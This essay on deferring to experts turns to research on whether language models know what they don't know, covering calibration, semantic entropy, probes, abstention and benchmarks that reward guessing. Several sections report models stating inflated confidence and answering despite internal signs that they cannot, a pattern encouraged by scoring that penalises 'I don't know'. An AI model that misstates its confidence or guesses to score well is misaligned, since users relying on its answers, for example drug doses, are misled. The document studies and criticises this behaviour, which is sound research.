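Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons when an expert tells you something. Linda Zagzebski argues that if you recognise someone as an authority, her belief should replace your reasons for and against it. Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger think you should usually weigh what she says together with everything else you know.

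The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the pharmacist is right 95% of the time and Tom 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and when they do, the pharmacist will be right about 89% of the time. If Tom always follows her, he too will be right 95% of the time. If he overrules her in a tenth of their disagreements, with no special insight into when she is wrong, he will be right only 92.5% of the time. Raz concludes that Tom can match her accuracy only by letting her judgement replace his own.

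Lackey replies that Tom could do even better than the pharmacist by overruling her only when he is certain that she is wrong. This works if his certainty is a reliable sign of her mistakes, but that is a lot to assume, because Helen would be certain too. A defender of replacement can add that if Tom can spot the pharmacist's mistakes on some questions, she isn't the authority on those questions.

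The example of Alice shows what is wrong with this defence. You know much less than she does about the weather, and you cannot tell on which days she will be wrong, but you can still improve on her forecasts because you know that her 75% is slightly too high. Raz is right about yes-or-no answers from someone whose pattern of mistakes you know nothing about. When you do know the pattern, you should correct for it, just as we could correct the confidence of an agent whose records we had kept.

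You may also know something about the case that the expert doesn't. If Tom has just weighed the patient and the pharmacist hasn't seen the result, he shouldn't simply adopt her opinion. Adam Elga suggests that in such cases you should believe what the expert would believe if she had your evidence. That is often hard to guess, so Tom should tell the pharmacist the weight and ask again. If she has already taken the weight into account, he shouldn't count it again as a separate reason. For example, if they both think the patient needs the lower dose because she is light, Tom shouldn't become more certain of it than the pharmacist is.

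Tom also can't be entirely sure that the pharmacist knows better. Suppose he is 90% sure. She gives the lower dose a probability of 95%, and he would have given it 30%. A simple way to combine these is to weight each opinion by the chance that it is the better one, which gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%. Tom is then weighing her opinion with his own, as Lackey recommends, but the result is so close to hers that the two sides will seldom disagree about what he should do.

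Lackey and Jäger therefore seem to be right in principle, and Raz and Zagzebski are right that our own opinion usually adds little. People already give advice less weight than they should, so a rule that lets them weigh it against their own opinion may do harm in practice. A reasonable compromise is to adjust an expert's opinion only if you can name something she doesn't know or a mistake she tends to make.

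### Four thousand pills

A well-known objection to replacement is that it would require blind trust. If your doctor, who has always given you good advice, told you to take 4,000 pills every hour, you obviously shouldn't take them. But Lackey asks how you could even recognise that the advice is outrageous if the doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons about the treatment.

Zagzebski answers that you can be more certain that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour than that your doctor is a good guide to your health. The requirement is that you follow her *if* you regard her as an authority, so you can also meet it by no longer regarding her as one. Suppose you first thought there was a 1% chance that you had misjudged her, and a one-in-a-million chance that any treatment could call for that many pills. If she then tells you to take them, you should conclude that you misjudged her or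 that she misspoke.

This answer protects the patient, but it gives up much of what made replacement distinctive, because you still have to use your own reasons about the treatment in deciding whether to trust the doctor at all. It could also let people reject advice they should accept. If Ruth tells Helen that the cut-off is 50 kilograms, Helen may feel surer of her own rule than of Ruth's competence, and decide that Ruth isn't an authority on paracetamol. She would be reasoning as the patient does. The patient is right only because nearly everyone has good evidence that 4,000 pills would be dangerous, whereas Helen's confidence in her rule isn't based on good evidence.

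Checking whether advice sounds absurd also doesn't protect people from bad advice that sounds reasonable. Nobody on Dora's ward thought one gram of paracetamol sounded absurd, because it is the usual dose.

### Moral questions

Suppose Tom discovers that he once gave a patient too much paracetamol, and that it did no harm. If he is unsure whether to tell the patient, he could ask a colleague whose judgement he admires and do as she says. Many people who would happily defer to the colleague about the dose would find it strange to defer to her about whether to tell the patient.

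One reason is that people disagree about who the moral experts are. Peter Singer has argued that moral philosophers have some advantages because they are trained in argument and have more time than most people to think about moral questions. Others would go to a religious leader, or to a grandmother who has seen a lot of life. Goldman's best kind of evidence is hard to find here, because no event like an eclipse will show everybody who was right about honesty. Socrates ran into the same problem when he asked Alcibiades whom Pericles had made wiser. And if there are no moral truths, there is nothing for a moral expert to know.

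Total Trust doesn't settle whom to trust on moral questions either. Trusting an expert in that sense means letting her decide for you, using her probabilities to pursue *your* goals. That works well if, for example, you both want a patient to recover and she knows more about drugs. But in moral questions people often disagree about which goals to have, and a better estimate of the consequences won't resolve that.

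Those who object to moral deference often grant that it could give people true beliefs. Alison Hills argues that we should aim for moral understanding, which means grasping *why* something is right or wrong. If Tom tells the patient about the mistake only because his colleague said so, he may do the right thing without seeing what he owes the patient. He couldn't explain his decision to her very well, and he might not know what to do if the next case were slightly different. Jäger similarly thinks that a good authority on any subject should help us understand it as well as give us answers.

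David Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people whom our decisions affect. If Tom knows that his colleague is more likely to be right but follows his own judgement anyway, he raises the risk of wronging somebody. It would be odd for Tom to tell that person that he took the risk for the sake of his own moral understanding. He can also defer now and try to understand later, so he doesn't always have to choose between the two.

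Enoch's argument is strong if Tom knows that his colleague is more reliable, but that is hard to establish. He may have some evidence if he has often disagreed with her, thought it over for a few months, and concluded that she had been right. That resembles a track record, because he can now judge answers that he couldn't have reached at the time. But he may have come to agree with her because he admires her, and someone who admired a worse colleague could have had the same experience.

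## Can language models tell what they do not know?

Tom could also ask a language model for the dose. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text one short piece at a time, and they will usually answer a question like his. People disagree about whether these programs know anything in the full sense, but Tom mainly needs to find out whether a model's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. On average it usually is, but the confidence that models state tends to be too high. Stated confidence also seems to depend heavily on how consistently a model gives the same answer, so an error that it makes every time can look like knowledge.

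### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. Tom can add "How likely is this to be right, from 0 to 100?" to his question. This works with any model, but the model generates the number as it does any other text, and the number may not refer to what he thinks it does. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, told 14 models to report 0 if they had declined to answer a question. The models did so for between about 7% and 80% of the questions they declined, depending on the model. Some often gave figures like 0.95 instead, which may have expressed confidence that declining was right.

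Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities behind its answer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. If a question has options A to D and the model gives "B" a probability of 80%, we can treat that as its confidence in B. However, companies often keep these probabilities private. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) also note in *ConfidenceBench* that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can distort the probabilities. Free-text answers are harder to interpret because a model may divide its probability between equivalent answers such as "500 milligrams" and "half a gram".

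Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers. So another method is to ask the question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

The last method requires access to the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while processing a question. Researchers record these numbers for many questions whose answers they know. They fit a simple formula, called a *probe*, that predicts from the numbers whether the model will be right.

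Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could assess fairly accurately what they knew, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models to judge answers already given, and trained them to predict, before seeing any options, whether they would know an answer.

### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known method based on repeated answers. It has three steps:

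1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second program does this by checking whether one answer follows from another, so that "500 milligrams" and "half a gram" end up together.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is *entropy*. In the simplest version, if p is the share of answers in a group, we add up the following over all the groups:

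H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose Tom asks a model for the dose ten times. Five answers mean 500 milligrams, three mean one gram and two mean 750 milligrams, so the entropy is about 1.5. If all ten had meant 500 milligrams, it would have been 0. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in ten ways. If we counted each wording separately, ten different wordings would give an entropy of 3.3 whether the model gave the same dose every time or picked doses at random.

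High semantic entropy suggests that the answer is probably wrong. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than the probabilities of individual pieces of text did, and systems that used it to decide which questions to answer were more accurate. Measuring semantic entropy doesn't require retraining or an answer key.

The method works much like Socrates' test of contradiction, and it also misses errors that are consistent. A model that has learned Helen's rule will answer "one gram" ten times and get an entropy of 0, the same score as a model that has learned the right rule. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to catch such errors. They aim to detect *confabulations*, which are arbitrary wrong answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes these as often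 differing from one attempt to the next.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Showing a model many of its own mistakes during training might remove this blind spot. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what a model learns from such training. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model had to predict how likely it was to be right. The researchers kept whole topics, such as ophthalmology, out of the training and used them for the test.

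Before training the models, the researchers asked each one for a number. These numbers had almost no relationship to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. After the researchers adjusted the models and added a trained probe, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73.

Yax and colleagues then compared the new confidence with two things. They defined *accuracy* on a question as the probability that the model gave to the right option, and *consistency* as how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong. Consistency is 1 minus the entropy of the model's answers divided by the highest entropy possible. With four options, the two can differ sharply:

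| How the model divides its probability | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The model in the last row is in Helen's position. If training had taught the models to detect their own errors, their confidence on such questions should have been close to zero.

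On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency but only 0.81 with its accuracy. On many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, its confidence was far too high, and it never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing among four options.

In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the model was tested on easy multiplication after training that included easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

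Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two skills. One is to detect how settled their answer is, which is possible for any question. The other is to recognize the kinds of question they get wrong, which they learn from their results, as an outside observer could. Similarly, a doctor may learn from an audit of her prescriptions that she is bad at children's doses, but she won't learn anything from it about her surgery.

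This explains why models have such difficulty detecting their own firmly held errors. Models learn from text that contains mistakes, so they may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If a model could tell that its settled answer was wrong, it could choose another. Yax and colleagues cite a study of human perception in which people's confidence also followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

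Consistency is still worth measuring. If a model is usually right when it gives the same answer every time, its consistency is a fair guide to its accuracy, and a better one as the model improves at the subject.

The jump from 0.04 to 0.73 overstates the effect of training, because the researchers asked for a number before training and used a probe afterwards. They couldn't use the probe before training because an untrained probe gives arbitrary results. The comparison between accuracy and consistency doesn't have this problem.

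It is less clear how far the results apply to the strongest models. All ten models were small and had to answer without reasoning step by step. A model that can reason may be able to check its first answer, as Meno's slave boy did when he counted the squares, and so discover a mistake that it would otherwise repeat every time.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, seem more optimistic. They trained models to decide, before trying a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They first recorded which problems a model could solve in five attempts, then rewarded it for choosing to solve those and pass on the rest. On mathematical problems, this raised one small model's score for telling which ones it could solve from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The skill also carried over to other subjects and sets of problems.

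This doesn't conflict with the results of Yax and colleagues, because consistency tracking carried over to new subjects too. Yang and colleagues also tested sorting the problems by sampling five answers to each and checking whether they agreed. This method scored 0.78, nearly the same as the trained model, so the model may mostly have learned to predict how consistent its answers would be. But the trained model didn't need to write out five solutions first.

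### Familiar names and missing facts

Researchers have also looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline by default. When a question mentions a name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, parts of the network that detect known entities switch this circuit off. The circuit can also be switched off when the model recognises a name but lacks the facts the question asks for, as can happen with Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Familiarity with paracetamol misled staff on Dora's ward in a similar way.

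Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns inside models that detect whether the model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Changing these patterns in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, changed what the model did. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extended this work to other languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the recognition mechanism worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones. So familiarity, like consistency, can't distinguish Helen from Ruth.

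Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model responds to questions that nobody could answer. Some had no definite answer, and others asked about a passage that lacked the necessary information. For each question, they took the model's score for the most likely way to begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely way to begin declining, such as "I don't know". If the difference was positive, the model almost always answered.

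Across ten models, this difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average discrimination of about 81%. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models tended to answer those anyway.

The researchers then identified the parts of each network that most affected whether the model answered or declined, typically about 5% of the network. A network processes a question in a series of layers. The parts that promote declining tend to act in later layers than those that promote answering, and often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer. When the researchers amplified the parts that promote answering, the models almost stopped declining questions they could answer. But even when they amplified the parts that promote declining a thousandfold, the models still answered some questions that had no answer.

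The two accounts seem to disagree about which response comes first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining is the default and familiarity switches it off, whereas in the ten models the signal for answering builds up first. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic studied a different model and looked at names rather than unanswerable questions. In both accounts, a model can answer because the signal for answering is stronger than the signal against it.

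Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. To show that the model had the information, they trained a small program to read the parts they had identified and decide whether the model should answer. The program was right about 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the model's own preference. It also reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%.

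The models resemble the pharmacist who adjusted Dora's heparin but not her paracetamol. In both cases, the relevant information was available and had some effect, but not on the decision where it was needed. This is not enough to conclude that the models recognise their ignorance and answer anyway.

Semantic entropy did little better than chance at separating these two kinds of question, with an average discrimination of about 53%. One possible reason is that a model can answer an unanswerable question consistently, for example by replying every time that nobody knows. The study of the circuit didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't show whether an error like Helen's has any internal sign.

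### Do weaker models overrate themselves more?

The Dunning–Kruger pattern also appears in language models. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models overestimated their performance more than stronger ones. The models also overestimated their performance more in rare languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, where they did worst.

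The statistical explanation for the four people who all guessed seven out of ten could also apply here. The researchers leave this possibility open, and their correlations don't help settle it, because they relate performance to the gap between two kinds of confidence rating, not to the gap between confidence and performance. The paper also gives identical correlations and significance levels for the six models and for the 37 languages, which suggests that somebody copied one set of figures by mistake.

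Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, provide better evidence. They gave three models practical computing tasks, such as configuring a server, and asked each to predict its chance of success before it started. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest open-weight models, and the other two are small. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the results were roughly as follows:

| Model | Success rate | Average prediction | Overestimate |
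|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |

The models' success rates differ by 31 points, but their average predictions differ by only about 9. So the weakest model overestimates itself the most, mainly because it fails more often but predicts almost as high a chance of success. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

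Another of their tests resembles the one in which Kruger and Dunning had students mark each other's papers. For each task, every model was given the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had to choose the one most likely to have succeeded. A random choice would have succeeded on 42% of tasks, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. GLM-5.2 reached about 65%, and the small models reached 54% and 55%. Since all three judged the same attempts, these scores show that they differed in how well they recognised success, not just in how often they achieved it.

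Weaker models therefore seem to be worse at telling good answers from bad ones, as less skilled people are, but this depends on the task. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) used 108 medical questions to measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination was 92% for GPT-5 and 64% for GPT-5 nano, its smallest version. But GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model, scored 87%, higher than the larger GPT-4.1 mini at 79%. Another model made no mistakes, so its discrimination could not be measured.

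### How well do the strongest models judge their answers?

Tests published in the second half of 2026 found large differences between leading models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were almost impossible to answer without having been at the scene, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed every answer and always stated 25% confidence would have scored about 0.19, and five models did worse than that.

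The near tie with the volunteer is misleading, because Brier scores also depend on how many answers are right. Gemini got 83% right. If it had stated 83% every time, like agent A, its score would have been 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at judging which answers to trust, though one person can't tell us much about people in general.

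Within each family of models, the larger ones scored better. GPT-5 also scored better with more reasoning effort, at about 0.12 on the two higher settings compared with 0.14 on the lowest. Newer models didn't always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' flagship models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models had either just the relevant documents or a whole folder to search. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 behaved very differently:

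| Model | Documents | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant ones only | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole folder | 98% | 79% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant ones only | 92% | 89% |
| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 88% | 78% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much like agent C, which was 99% sure of everything. Fable 5 was closer to calibrated, and it gave lower confidence to some of its mistakes. If we sort the answers from the whole-folder test into four confidence bands, discrimination is about 70% for Fable 5 and 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

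These figures probably make the models look more overconfident than they were. The automatic marking sometimes rejected right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the whole-folder test, the six models had stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of the answers marked wrong. Under provisional corrected marking, that share fell to about half, which still left many confident errors.

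Tom might try to catch such errors by asking a second company's model, much as the nurse could use a second thermometer. This should help, but less than he might expect, because the six models tended to get the same questions wrong. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under the original marking and 0.21 under the corrected one. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

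Şenol and colleagues asked models questions meant to be beyond their knowledge, including some about people and places that don't exist, and didn't let them reason before answering. On the questions a model answered without hedging, expected calibration error ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B. Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more willing to decline. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, had the second-best calibration of the 14 models but was the second least likely to decline or hedge.

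Mathematical research is a harder test because nobody knows the answers yet. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance on each. They excluded problems that were already solved or incorrectly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates averaged 62%, so it would have solved about 54 if they were accurate, but it solved nine.

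This is severe overconfidence, but the way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated it. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, selecting only the problems with high estimates will mostly pick those where it was too optimistic. The study can't show how well the model would have judged problems it expected not to solve.

The estimates were still useful for deciding what to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70 (7%). Its discrimination was 71%, although that figure is based on only nine successes, and some of those problems were closely related. Like the bold version of agent B, the model gave estimates that were far too high but ranked the problems usefully, so a mathematician with a record of its results could correct them. It solved three of the eight problems that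 it rated between 80% and 89%, which suggests reading "80%" as a little better than one chance in three.

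## Why do language models answer when they should abstain?

A language model that has learned Helen's dosing rule gives a wrong answer because it has no sign that the rule is false. But models also answer questions when they do have some sign that they can't answer correctly. This second failure looks easier to fix, because the model already has the information and only has to use it. One explanation is that the people who train and test models give them no credit for saying "I don't know".

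### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave unsolvable maths problems to five small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Many of the problems lacked a necessary fact. The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems, but they did so only 17% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. Otherwise they made up the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

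The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer at once. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could then correctly decline to answer. A probe of the models' internal states also distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, with an accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of their reasoning. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models could often explain, but this is weaker evidence because the question implied that the problem was unanswerable.

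Liu and colleagues used the probe to detect unsolvable problems and steer the models towards declining them. The models then declined 61% to 78% of the unsolvable problems, while their accuracy on solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models often contain a signal for declining that is too weak to stop them answering.

### Why models start out guessing

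The best-known explanation of why models guess is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. Their explanation begins with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. They argue that this stage leads to false statements even if everything in the collection is true.

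Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, we can estimate that about a fifth of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all. A model that imitates the data will still answer these questions with a date, since people usually do, and it will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. They expect few mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times in the data.

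Their general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. We can use any language model to sort them, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of acceptable responses and E the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the statements it classifies as true and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model can't sort unseen birthdays into true and false better than chance, its sorting error is a half, and nearly every such birthday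 it writes will be false.

Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ "calibrated", which refers to how often it writes things, not to the confidence it states. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but pretraining would penalise it for imitating human text poorly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could use the training that follows pretraining to teach models to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the model's best guess has any chance of being right.

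OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests that were prominent on public leaderboards in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6. A model may therefore still score higher by making something up than by saying "I don't know".

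### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence, q, is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% sure would expect to lose 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 80% sure would expect to gain 0.2. With t = 0 there is no penalty, so the model should always guess. The rule is equivalent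 to Chow's rule for systems that can decline to answer, with declining counted as a quarter of an error when t is 75%.

Teachers have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, because no single penalty suits every use. For example, wrongly guessing how many people a lift can carry does more harm than wrongly guessing the meaning of an acronym.

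Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this on four leading models in February 2026 (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The table shows results on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score if told about the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
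| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

All four models scored higher when the question stated the penalty. Declining at random couldn't have raised their scores, because it would have moved the scores towards zero. So the models probably had some information about which of their answers were doubtful, and in the ordinary test they gave many of those answers anyway.

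But the sign wasn't good enough for higher stakes. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by declining to answer anything. These models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which Sánchez tested, and newer models may do better.

Kalai and colleagues also tried having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. This reduced Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9% and its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who judges models only by accuracy would reject the change, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it raises the score from 43 to 52. The researchers report that checking two answers helped at every stated penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the model there chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

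### How much do the tests explain?

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on most tests, but this doesn't prove that models guess because of the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1%, although their makers compete on many of the same leaderboards. Developers can evidently teach a model to decline if they are willing to lose some accuracy.

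Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts that tests should change but thinks this won't be enough. New scoring would change which finished models look best, but it would affect training only where developers also train on the test. It wouldn't determine how cautious a company makes its product. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

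Users also rarely say how bad a mistake would be. A model could learn to decline when a question states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests, which state no penalty, are closer to real use in this way. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful answers such as "I would guess 500 milligrams, but check".

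Finally, a penalty can only help a model choose well if its confidence is some guide to its accuracy. A model that is 99% sure of Helen's rule will answer both when a mistake loses 3 points and when it loses 9. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, measured how serious this problem is by averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer given with confidence s then earns s points, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s). At 70% confidence a mistake loses about 0.5 points, but at 99% it loses about 3.6, which cancels more than three right answers at that confidence.

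All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA. Someone who used the models' stated confidence to decide which answers to accept would have done worse, on average across the thresholds, than someone who ignored the models altogether. The larger models scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions, so the problem depends on the task.

### Reasoning about a missing weight

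*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer outright. In one example, similar to the question about paracetamol, a dog owner says that a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs. Other questions rest on a false assumption, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

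The models did well on questions nobody knows the answer to, but on one medical set they almost never declined to answer. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues used another model to judge whether each response declined to answer. Its judgements matched human ones 88% of the time, so small differences between models may only reflect judging errors.

They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models each was trained from. Training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. Letting them reason at greater length usually made them more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning always has this effect, and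 both pairs are now old.

A likely cause is that developers often train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward only the right one, so "I don't know" gets no credit, as in the tests. In a separate series of models that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, the training stage with such rewards made abstention worse.

### Training models to decline

If models answer when they should abstain because of how they are rewarded, developers could change the reward. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable one, it earned 1 point for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". They report that the model handled unanswerable problems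 about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and still did well on answerable ones.

These rewards teach a model to decline problems it thinks are likely to be unanswerable, which is narrower than teaching it to admit ignorance. If the model is sure that a problem has an answer, it should always guess, because a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" loses one. Suppose it would have a 50% chance of solving the problem if the problem were solvable. Even if it could explain perfectly what was missing, it should decline only if it thought the problem was at least 60% likely to be unanswerable. Tom's question about the dose has an answer, so this training would encourage a model in his position to guess.

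Another approach is to reward models for stating their confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues proposed training of this kind in a 2025 paper that Kalai and colleagues cite, *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. If its answer has a probability q of being right and it states s, it expects

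q − [(s − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (s − q)²

If the reward also scores stated confidence, a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model says 10%, and -0.78 if it says 99%. A reward for accuracy alone would average 0.1 in both cases. The model still answers everything, but the user can tell from the stated confidence which answers to ignore.

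Models may not need to be trained to decline. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a model to abstain. The first is TruthRL, an existing training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. The second leaves the original model unchanged and withholds its least certain answers, as measured by semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. The paper sets the entropy cutoff so that both systems answer the same share of questions.

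TruthRL made fewer errors because the training had also made its answers more accurate. It was no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With either method, the original model had been wrong on about 84% of the questions left unanswered.

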